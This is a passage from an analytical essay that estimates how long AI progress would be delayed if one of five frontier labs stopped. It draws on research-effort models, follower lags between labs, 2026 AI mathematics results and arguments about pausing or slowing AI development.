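Much recent work on AI, such as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), focuses on the ratio because it helps determine whether progress would keep accelerating if AI systems did their own research. Duplication and rising difficulty can offset each other in that case. But the ratio isn't enough to estimate the effect of losing a lab, because the immediate slowdown depends only on $\lambda$.

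Researchers can separate the exponents only if effort departs from a steady trend. Even then, the measurements may be too crude. Erdil and colleagues report that the data often can't rule out a $\lambda$ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress. Since that is implausible, the result mostly shows how poorly the available figures measure effort. For example, a count of people working on chess programs leaves out ideas that came from other fields.

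Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Because the period is short and every group has the same problem, rising difficulty would be less likely to be mistaken for duplication. The experiment would be a good test of how well one lab can use extra researchers, but it would be less informative about several labs, because rivals mostly can't divide up the work as agents on one team can.

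Trammell also argues that $\lambda$ shouldn't stay constant as effort grows. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and today's tools can coordinate only so many researchers at once. Beyond that limit, extra effort adds nothing. If AI agents pushed the labs past it, losing a fifth of the field's research capacity might cause almost no delay. But Trammell notes that copies of one model share its biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. Agents at a rival lab that uses a different model might therefore contribute more than the same number of extra agents at the first lab.

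The effect of a lab's departure also depends on whether the field loses its researchers, its chips or both. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input at a frontier lab and people for about one-third. If the two can partly substitute for each other, losing a fifth of the field's researchers while keeping all the chips in use would cut effective research effort by about 7%, and losing a fifth of the chips while keeping all the researchers would cut it by about 14%. The losses could be much larger if experiments need both in fixed proportions, but the evidence on that is inconclusive.

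### When labs keep their results secret

The slowdown formula assumes that every lab can immediately build on every other lab's results. Under that assumption, it doesn't matter which lab is ahead, and losing any lab that does a fifth of the research would slow the field by the same amount.

Under full secrecy, by contrast, each lab has its own $A$, which depends only on its own research, and the most advanced lab sets the frontier. As in the earlier example of labs A and B, losing a follower doesn't delay the frontier, while losing a leader that is four months ahead delays it by four months, provided the second lab can keep up the leader's pace.

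Sharing therefore makes followers more important, and it can make the leader less important. With shared results, constant effort and a $\lambda$ of 0.75, the delay from losing any one of five equal labs would reach four months only after the field had made about 22 months' worth of progress. If effort triples every year, the delay never reaches four months.

Full secrecy, though, would slow every lab down much more than the loss of one lab would slow the field. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, a lab using only its own fifth of the field's research would move at about 30% of the speed it could reach with everybody's results. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the figure is about 53%.

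Ordinary companies learn from one another's research. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) found that the useful knowledge other American firms gain from a firm's research outweighs the business they can lose to it. They estimate that the total return to society is at least twice the return to the firm that pays for the research.

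Firms in the same field may all do more research when the field is promising, which can look as though they are learning from each other. To get around this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to scientific opportunity. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found knowledge spillovers of broadly similar size. The ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4.

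These ratios measure economic value, so they can't be used to estimate how long discoveries would be delayed without a particular firm. Two firms might both profit from a discovery that the second would have made a month later anyway. But the ratios are good evidence against treating a follower's research as useless to the leader. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research benefits others less, because smaller firms tend to work in technological niches. A lab working on the same problems as everyone else may give its rivals more ideas, although they would also have found more of those ideas themselves.

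Frontier labs also use research from outside the group. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and were used in computer vision before language models. They add that OpenAI's work often draws on academic research. A lab that does 20% of the frontier labs' research might do only 15% of all the research those labs use. With a $\lambda$ of 0.75 and constant effort, a year's progress would then take 1.6 months longer without that lab, instead of 2.2. This adjustment may overstate outsiders' contribution, because they can rarely test whether their ideas work at the scale of the largest models.

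If labs share only some of their ideas and the leader leaves, the field loses that lab's lead, and the remaining labs slow down because they no longer receive its ideas. If a follower leaves, the only effect is that the other labs slow down to the extent that they were using its work.

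## How closely do the leading AI labs follow one another?

How much losing a leader would matter depends partly on how far ahead the leading labs usually are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures such leads with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for about a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

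The seven-week figure understates how long labs stay ahead, because the model that ends a lead sometimes comes from the same lab. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led for 103 days, from 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, until 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. Counting by model splits that lead between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, whose scores differ by less than half a point.

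Leads this short are also hard to measure. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents about 26 days of progress. A two-point error in a model's score therefore represents about seven weeks, which is as long as the median lead. The 90% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score runs from 151.5 to 159.4.

### Chinese and open-weight models

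Chinese labs are further behind. Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models from 2023 to December 2025 and found that every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The shortest gap was four months, and the longest was the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of three months. It puts the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. This comparison overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The open-weight gap is probably shorter than the Chinese one because some open-weight models are American, such as Meta's Llama series, and because the averages cover different years.

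The length of a gap depends a good deal on how it is measured. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. A gap therefore keeps growing until a Chinese lab releases a better model. The latest gap was still open when the data stopped in December 2025. By then, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which had come out eight months earlier.

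scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that labs release models only every few weeks or months, so two labs' scores seldom match exactly. Suppose the leader's models score 100 in January and 110 in May, and a follower's model scores 105 in July. The gap is six months counting from the January model and two months counting from the May model. A straight line between the leader's two models would reach 105 in March, for a gap of four months. Epoch's rule gives two months, so its gaps tend to be short.

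### From o1 to its followers

An index mixes many abilities, so it helps to track a single one, such as reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI released the first widely available models trained to do this, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, put a preview of a similar model online 69 days later, on 20 November. Alibaba followed on 28 November and Google on 19 December. DeepSeek released the full model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, along with its weights and a description of its training.

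By then OpenAI had released a stronger model, the full o1, which Epoch dates to 17 December 2024. R1 scores 139 on Epoch's index, above o1-mini's 137 but below the full o1's 143. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model from another lab to pass the full o1, on 31 March 2025, 104 days after the full o1 came out and 200 days after o1-preview. The follower lag for reasoning models is therefore between ten weeks and six and a half months, depending on whether catching up means showing the same kind of ability or matching the leader's level.

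These followers were only partly independent of OpenAI. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley showed that language models could do better with more computation on each answer. DeepSeek and Google DeepMind were already close to the idea behind o1, so they might have reached it without OpenAI. But OpenAI published charts showing that o1's scores kept rising with more training and more computation per answer. Rivals then knew that a large investment in the method would produce better results, even though OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and gave few details of the training.

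Several labs also achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes this as the moment when many mathematicians began to take AI seriously. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google DeepMind on 21 July. Each solved five of the six problems with an unreleased model.

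The two-day gap between the announcements is almost no evidence of which lab was ahead. The contest takes place once a year, so two labs that became good enough many months apart, between July 2024 and July 2025, would both win their first gold in the same week. Google DeepMind had missed gold by one point in 2024, using more specialised systems.

### Proofs hours apart

In late 2026, two labs solved some of the same open problems in mathematics at nearly the same time, although the problems had no deadline. The closest case is VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. According to *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, both labs proved it using the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers in much the same way as the determinant, but without the minus signs. They proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent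 grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

Anthropic posted its proof of the algebraic version of P ≠ NP 3 hours and 47 minutes before OpenAI posted its own, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 新智元. It gives the times as 05:43 and 09:30 on 24 November in Beijing (still 23 November in America). Valiant had posed the problem 47 years earlier.

Could OpenAI have copied it? The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that the techniques looked similar. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs use a kind of compression followed by diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field. But for a table with $n$ rows and columns, the two labs proved that the number of operations must be at least

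$$\exp\!\left(\Omega(\log^{4/3}n)\right)\ \text{(Anthropic)},\qquad \exp\!\left(\Omega(\log^{5/4}n)\right)\ \text{(OpenAI)}$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". OpenAI's bound is the weaker one. A lab that had copied Anthropic's proof would have had little reason to prove less, and OpenAI also published some 440,000 lines of machine-checkable proof, against Anthropic's 73,000. It almost certainly had its own proof before Anthropic posted.

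The two labs are much less likely to have found their proofs within four hours of each other. If each had found its proof at a random moment in the same 60 days, the chance of the two being that close together would have been about 1 in 190. More probably, one or both labs already had a proof, and something prompted them to publish, such as seeing the other lab do so.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis provides better evidence of this. It held that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Both labs announced on 26 October that their models had disproved it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The Russian science journalist Самойлова (2026) describes the two results as independent in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*.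 But OpenAI had held its result for some time. It first gave the proof to a group of outside experts, including the two people who had proposed the hypothesis, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The experts found the first version unreadable and produced a clearer one before OpenAI published anything.

### Results that only one lab published

Close races attract attention, so we also need to look at results that came from one lab alone. The table lists eight of the best-known results from 2026. Its sources are Aaronson's post on VP ≠ VNP, the reports on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Fortune (2026), and Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized*, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

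| Result | Date in 2026 | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in geometry | May | OpenAI |
| Jacobian conjecture | July | Anthropic |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | OpenAI |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4 | 6 October | OpenAI |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Both |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November | Anthropic |
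| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Both |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4 | 24 November | OpenAI |

Only one lab produced each of six of the eight results, and both labs produced the other two. Counting each lab's successes separately gives ten, and the other lab also succeeded in four of those cases, or 40%. Eight results are far too few for a reliable rate, and the rate is probably higher for famous results like these than for others. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and rivals had probably been working on only a few of them.

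As with other singletons, the lack of backups doesn't mean the other lab was far behind. By October, AI had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which gave everyone working on the problem a better starting point. One commenter on Aaronson's post asked whether a human mathematician had proved the full hypothesis several months earlier, in a far shorter paper.

Matrix multiplication is a somewhat better test. Its exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. On 6 October OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, which left open whether it could be lower. Other labs then had seven weeks to settle this famous question, and OpenAI again did so first. Rivals may not have tried very hard, though, and Aaronson says he had often heard colleagues express great confidence that the exponent was 2.

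### What followers get from the leader

A follower lag can be much shorter than the time the follower would have needed alone. Let $W$ be the wait for the follower's own discovery, counted from the leader's date, and let $C$ be the time it would take the follower to copy the leader. The observed lag is then whichever is shorter:

$$L=\min(C,\,W)$$

Suppose a lab can copy a new method in four months. The observed lag will be four months whether the lab would have found the method by itself in five months or in five years.

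The lags for o1 may well be of this kind. Training a model to reason starts from an existing language model and takes much less time than building a new one, so a lab that saw o1 in September could have had a first version by November. DeepSeek then published its method, which made copying even easier for other labs, including American labs that released reasoning models in February and March 2025.

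Labs also learn by hiring one another's researchers. In mid-2025, Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers, including some who had worked on o1, for a new lab. A researcher who changes labs can describe failed experiments, which papers usually leave out.

A lab can also copy another model more directly through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. DeepSeek tested this with its own R1 model. It trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter model with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. The first version solved 47% of the problems from a hard school mathematics contest. The second solved 73%, close to R1's own 80%.

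People disagree about how much this has helped Chinese labs keep up with American ones. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but said its training data included web pages with many answers written by those models. If a follower depends on distillation, we can infer very little from its lag about how it would do without a leader, because it would have no better model to learn from.

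### Models that labs keep to themselves

Release dates also differ from the dates on which labs reach a capability. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the dates when the leader and the follower finish their models, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the time each waits before releasing them. The gap between the releases is

$$(c_2-c_1)+(d_2-d_1)$$

If the leader waits seven months to release a finished model, the follower waits one, and the releases are three months apart, the leader finished nine months before the follower.

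Labs do sometimes wait this long to release a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3 with impressive test results on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. In the rankings, Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March and lost it 16 days later to o3. OpenAI may have been ahead throughout, although it could have improved o3 between December and April.

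Announcement dates can also make a lag look longer than it was. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Google's DeepMind had trained its first comparable model, Gopher, by the end of that year, about seven months later, but didn't announce it until December 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3. An outsider who relied on announcements would have judged OpenAI much harder to replace than it was.

The four-month gap between open and closed models is probably an underestimate. According to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, closed labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives an example. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, partner organisations were already using it, and the public release came later. In June, 21 notable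 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release.

Labs have been using unreleased models for mathematics too. OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP both came from internal models, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The file containing OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 23 September, 13 days before the release. A rival could have found the same proof during those 13 days and still appeared to come second.

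### Which lags can stand for the wait without the leader?

We can use the observed lag between a leader and a follower to estimate how much longer a result would have taken without the leader if the follower already had the result, or was bound to get it, before it could learn from the leader. Otherwise the lag is only a lower bound on that delay.

| Leader and follower | Gap in public dates | Use as an estimate of the wait |
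|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP: Anthropic, then OpenAI | 3 hours 47 minutes | Good, but the labs' private dates may differ by days or weeks |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis: OpenAI and Anthropic | Same day | The same |
| Olympiad gold: OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | 2 days | Weak, because the yearly contest can hide a gap of months |
| A score of 150: OpenAI's GPT-5, then Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days | Fair |
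| Passing the full o1: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days | Lower bound |
| Reasoning at length: OpenAI, then DeepSeek's preview | 69 days | Lower bound |
| GPT-4, then Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | About a year | Lower bound |
| American models, then Chinese ones | 7 months on average | Lower bound, probably much too low |

The gaps after GPT-5 and o1 were almost identical, at 103 and 104 days, but the two cases lead to different conclusions. GPT-5 improved on earlier models without introducing a method as new as o1's. Planning, training and testing a new flagship model usually takes longer than 103 days, so Google had probably started on Gemini 3 Pro before it saw GPT-5 and would probably have released it at about the same time anyway. The o1 models introduced a new approach, and rivals had enough time to adopt it.

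Even the good estimates apply only to a lab that leaves shortly before it would have succeeded. OpenAI could prove VP ≠ VNP without Anthropic in November 2026, but by then the two labs had been learning from each other for years. If Anthropic had closed in 2023, OpenAI's models might have been better or worse by 2026, and we can't tell which from the four-hour gap. Estimates based on the Covid vaccines have the same limitation.

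The lower bounds also have exceptions. They assume that both labs release their models equally promptly, which DeepMind did not do with Gopher. They also assume that the follower would not work harder in response, as the remaining firm does in Doraszelski's example of free imitation. The leader's chips and researchers might also become available. These gains could plausibly offset most of the loss for two labs that take turns in the lead, but they would have to be very large to make up for the loss of the leader's model to a follower that has depended on distilling it.

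## How long a delay do these base rates imply for a frontier AI lab?

Google took 103 days to pass GPT-5, and OpenAI took less than four hours to match Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP. Some historical base rates imply a much longer delay. Clancy uses a 2–3% yearly chance of rediscovery for an average paper, which implies that a replacement would take about 40 years on average. He suggests 10% for an important idea, which implies ten years. The choice of reference class can change the answer by a factor of a hundred, so it has to be made before estimating the delay.

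### Which past cases resemble a frontier lab?

| | Average paper | Major invention | Star life scientist | Firm in a two-firm market | Frontier AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see the goal? | Often only a few specialists | Usually | Yes, for the field's main questions | Yes | Yes, for most capabilities |
| Capable contestants | Usually one | Several, sometimes dozens | Many in neighbouring fields | Two | About five, plus followers |
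| What they share | Everything, once published | Patents and rumours | Papers, but know-how mainly with collaborators | Products that a rival can study | Products, some papers, and staff who change jobs |
| Cost of entry | Low | Low to moderate | Low | Very high | Very high |
| How success comes | At once | At once, then improvements | In many small steps | In steps | In steps, with an occasional new method |

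The average paper is the worst comparison for a frontier AI lab, because hardly anyone else is working on the same problem as the paper, whereas every frontier lab wants a model that can do a research engineer's job.

Major inventions are a closer comparison because many people could see the goal. Potter's strict count implies a 59% chance that someone else would have succeeded. The chance is surely higher for a foreseeable AI capability, because several well-equipped labs are working on it. But frontier AI is harder for a newcomer to enter, since it requires data centres, while a nineteenth-century inventor could start on a reaper in a workshop.

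The cost of entering frontier AI also weakens the comparison with star scientists, whose fields recovered because outsiders moved in. The loss of the stars' ideas does carry over to AI, and it reduced their former coauthors' independent output by about 5%. Intel and AMD are the closest match to the AI labs in cost and step-by-step progress, but there were only two of them, and they sold chips that lasted for years.

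No class of cases resembles the labs on all five points, so it makes sense to take each input from the cases that resemble them in that respect. AI's own follower lags are better evidence for the gap between first and second place than any historical case.

### An estimate in months

Suppose one of five frontier labs stops a year before the first of them would have reached some foreseeable capability. If that lab would have come first, the capability is delayed by its lead over the second lab. The other labs also progress more slowly without its research. If this delays them all equally, the total delay is the sum of the two.

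Let $p$ be the chance that the lab would have come first and $g$ the average gap to the next lab. Let $s$ be its share of the research that its rivals draw on, $f$ the part of its staff and computing power that they take over, and $\rho$ the change in their own effort. The expected delay in months is then

$$pg+12\left(\frac{1}{0.58+0.42R^{\lambda}}-1\right),\qquad R=\left[1-s(1-f)\right](1+\rho)$$

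$R$ is the fraction of the original research effort that remains. 0.42 is the share of AI progress that comes from better software, and 0.58 is the share that comes from growth in training compute, which should continue without the lab. If other labs absorb the lab's staff and chips, the slowdown is smaller, but the lab's separate attempt is still lost.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Delay if only this input changes |
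|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of coming first ($p$) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.4 to 2.6 months |
| Spread of the labs' dates (standard deviation), which sets $g$ | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 1.2 to 3.0 months |
| Share of the research ($s$) | 15% | 20% | 30% | 1.7 to 2.1 months |
| Research elasticity ($\lambda$) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.6 to 2.0 months |
| Change in rivals' effort ($\rho$) | +5% | −5% | −30% | 1.5 to 2.7 months |
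| Staff and computing power that rivals absorb ($f$) | 50% | 25% | None | 1.7 to 2.0 months |
| Expected delay with all inputs together | 0.5 months | 1.8 months | 6.5 months | |

The spreads of 3, 6 and 12 months give average gaps of 2, 4 and 8 months between the first lab and the second. The 4-month gap is close to the 103 days between the releases of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The large cut in rivals' effort comes from Gan's model, in the case where one of three labs almost stops. Zero absorption describes a lab that pauses but keeps its people and chips. The other values are judgements informed by the evidence in earlier sections.

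The middle estimate is a little under two months, but the actual delay would rarely be close to that. In seven cases out of ten, the lab would not have come first, so its exit causes only the slowdown of about 0.6 months. In the other three, the delay averages 4.6 months.

The answer depends most on the spread of the labs' dates. A lab's chance of coming first and its rivals' response matter about equally, and $\lambda$ matters little, even though economists disagree widely about it. Over one year, even a large difference in how much research the labs duplicate changes the date by less than two weeks.

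Some of the inputs are likely to be high together, because a clear leader would have a good chance of coming first, a long lead and a large share of the useful research. With those three inputs at their high values and the rest at their middle values, the delay is almost five months. It is much shorter for a lab that is closely matched with its competitors. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is likely to end up with less than a month of lead. If the average gap is one month, the middle estimate falls to 0.9 months.

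The delay also depends on when the lab leaves. If it left three years before the capability was due, the slowdown would grow from 0.6 months to 1.9, and the total delay to about three months. This estimate assumes constant research effort, so it is probably too high for labs that are still growing quickly.

### Ideas that nobody expects

The estimate assumes that rivals know what they are looking for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that most AI progress is incremental and that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer (the design behind current language models), arrive years apart. Fewer people look for such an idea before anyone has shown that it works, so constant hazard rates describe its discovery better than clustered dates do.

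Suppose a capability needs an idea that the whole field would take three years to find on average, and one lab has a 30% chance of finding it first. Losing that lab adds 15 months to the expected wait. If universities and smaller companies do half the searching, the lab's chance falls to 15% and the delay falls to about six months.

The delay also depends on whether the lab has already found the idea. If it has published the idea, its exit causes no delay. If it has found the idea but exits without telling anyone, the other labs need 51 months on average in the 30% case. The public waited about that long for RSA encryption after Cocks invented it in secret, though an AI lab's former employees would probably reveal the idea sooner.

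If there is a 10% chance that the capability needs such an idea, the overall expected delay rises from 1.8 months to 3.2.

Automated research may shorten these waits. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

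However, humans had chosen the agents' problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could suggest a better next step than its researchers had taken. When the researcher was about to go off course, its best model did so 64% of the time. When the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did so only about 20% of the time. Agents like these could quickly answer a question once somebody has posed it, as Planck's formula took minutes over lunch. It is less clear whether they would pose an unpopular question themselves, and copies of similar models may all overlook the same one.

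### How this compares with published estimates

Most published models estimate the effect of a rule on AI development, not the effect of losing one lab, but they give a sense of scale. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that both figures are medians of wide distributions.

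On those numbers, losing one lab would delay the full automation of AI research by about as much as the waiting period would. The waiting period has a larger effect on later milestones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. They found that the 14-day wait Anthropic has promised to try would delay it by 37 days. The delays are modest because a lab can continue its research with its best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

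The delay depends even more on which work a lab stops than on how long it stops. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Even so, a lab that announced a pause in its largest training runs but kept its researchers working would delay the field by far less than 1.8 months.

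Amodei has argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his own proposals would not add that much time. The exit of any single lab would not either, unless that lab was about to supply an idea that nobody else had.

One comparison in Gan's model gives a much longer delay, nearly ten months. If two labs had been racing from the start instead of three, each would have put 11% of its computing power into research instead of 50%, and they would have finished after 27.7 months instead of 18. The whole delay comes from the labs choosing to go slower.

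That result depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total danger stays the same when the number of labs changes. Each of two labs is then responsible for half of the danger, so it has more reason to be careful than one of three. A lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083 when there are three labs, or 0.050 when there are two. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the threshold for two labs is about 0.075 under Gan's equations, so they would slow down much less. An estimate of the delay from losing a lab can therefore depend on an assumption that seems unrelated to timing.

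### If every lab reasons in the same way

The case for slowing AI predates the current labs' interest in it. In 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by the researcher Katja Grace, argued that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea too quickly. Grace also questioned whether joining a race makes sense if winning it would probably be a disaster.

The estimates above partly support the common argument that one lab's restraint achieves almost nothing. Suppose there are five equal labs, each with a 20% chance of coming first, and the other inputs are at their middle values. If one lab stopped, the capability would be delayed by only 1.4 months. If all five stopped, the delay would be much longer than the seven months their separate delays add up to, because no lab near the front would be left.

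The length of the delay depends on the followers. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a follower that needs a year to close a six-month gap and then progresses at about 13% of the leader's speed. If the followers are like this one and everyone's research capacity doubles each year, a capability that the leaders would have reached a year after stopping arrives 27 months late. A government could shorten this delay considerably by giving the follower a lot of money.

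Those assumptions may be too pessimistic about Chinese labs, but the mechanism is plausible. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear slowing alone would cede the frontier to China. The argument only partly answers that fear, because a slow follower can still overtake a leader that has stopped.

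Vitalik Buterin makes a moral argument from the same symmetry. He appeals to the Golden Rule and Kant, and asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A plan for careful companies to race ahead because they are the good ones fails this test, since their rivals believe the same about themselves. However thoughtful the plan's supporters are, he thinks it amounts in practice to the cruder view that America must win.

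One objection is that a lab that follows a good rule that its rivals ignore gets only the results of its own restraint. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Buterin's argument gives labs a good reason to want a common rule, but it doesn't show that one lab can bring the rule about by acting as if it already existed.

Many people inside the labs want such a rule. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warns that checking whether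 they had would be hard, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

In September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan notes that it sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

A lab that stops alone might still reduce risk, even if it causes no delay. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own danger of catastrophe. When one of three labs cuts its research almost to zero, the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Only about four of those 18 percentage points come from rivals slowing down, and the rest come from the danger the restrained lab no longer creates.

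Restraint by one lab in three therefore achieves 27% of what a common rule would. Gan is right that one lab's restraint achieves "much less than a common rule", but the result also suggests that it achieves something. The benefit would be smaller if the danger came mainly from whichever lab got there first, because another lab would then take the restrained lab's place.

### If the replacement is less careful

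The labs' stronger argument for continuing concerns who would replace them. According to Anthropic, a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world needs. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that safety measures are expensive, so companies can afford them only if they have some market power and a lead over at least the trailing firms. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

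A careful lab may also do good even when it isn't winning. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. A lab that left the race might lose much of this influence.

We can roughly compare such losses with the value of the delay. In Gan's model, slowing development by 1.8 months lowers the probability of a catastrophe by about 2.4 percentage points if that probability starts at 25%, and by about four points if it starts at 75%. Suppose the departing lab had a 30% chance of coming first. Its exit does more harm than good if the lab that wins in its place would make a catastrophe more likely by over 8 points in the 25% case, or over about 14 points in the 75% case.

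Those thresholds assume that safety research continues at the same pace, and they leave out the danger the lab itself creates and its influence on others. But they show that the argument alone doesn't settle whether the lab should stay. People who think the labs are about equally careful should welcome even a short delay, while those who think one lab is far safer than the rest could reasonably want it to stay, but would have to defend the claim that it is so much safer.

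This is hard to do from inside a lab. Every lab can believe it is more careful than the one that would replace it, but they can't all be right. The belief also gives each lab a reason to speed up, which leaves less time even when the belief is correct.

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety work takes time even if AI systems do most of it. If humanity will not survive without a significant slowdown, he writes, then people who oppose any slowdown have in effect planned to die. But he also worries that badly designed restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is much less worried about stopping too much, because she thinks the stakes of doing too little are far larger. Her argument supports a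 rule that binds every lab better than it supports one lab's exit, which leaves the others building the same systems.

A lab could also pause without exiting for good. Under Irving's plan for a conditional pause, the lab would keep its revenue and some of its influence, and it could return before a less careful rival had led for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a similar pause by a leading programme with one weaker rival. The leader can pause for up to 12 months, while continuing its safety research, before the rival overtakes it. In the model, this lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 6.7% if both pause for two years. No frontier lab has a large enough lead to pause for nearly that long, so the result applies better to the American labs as a group than to any one of them.

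The lab would also return with more computing power than it had when it stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that the lab would then pass later milestones faster than it otherwise would, making up part of the delay. In that model, passing quickly through dangerous levels of capability can lower the total risk. But if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, the faster catch-up could make the pause harmful, and a lab that resumed at full speed would lose some of the benefit of pausing.
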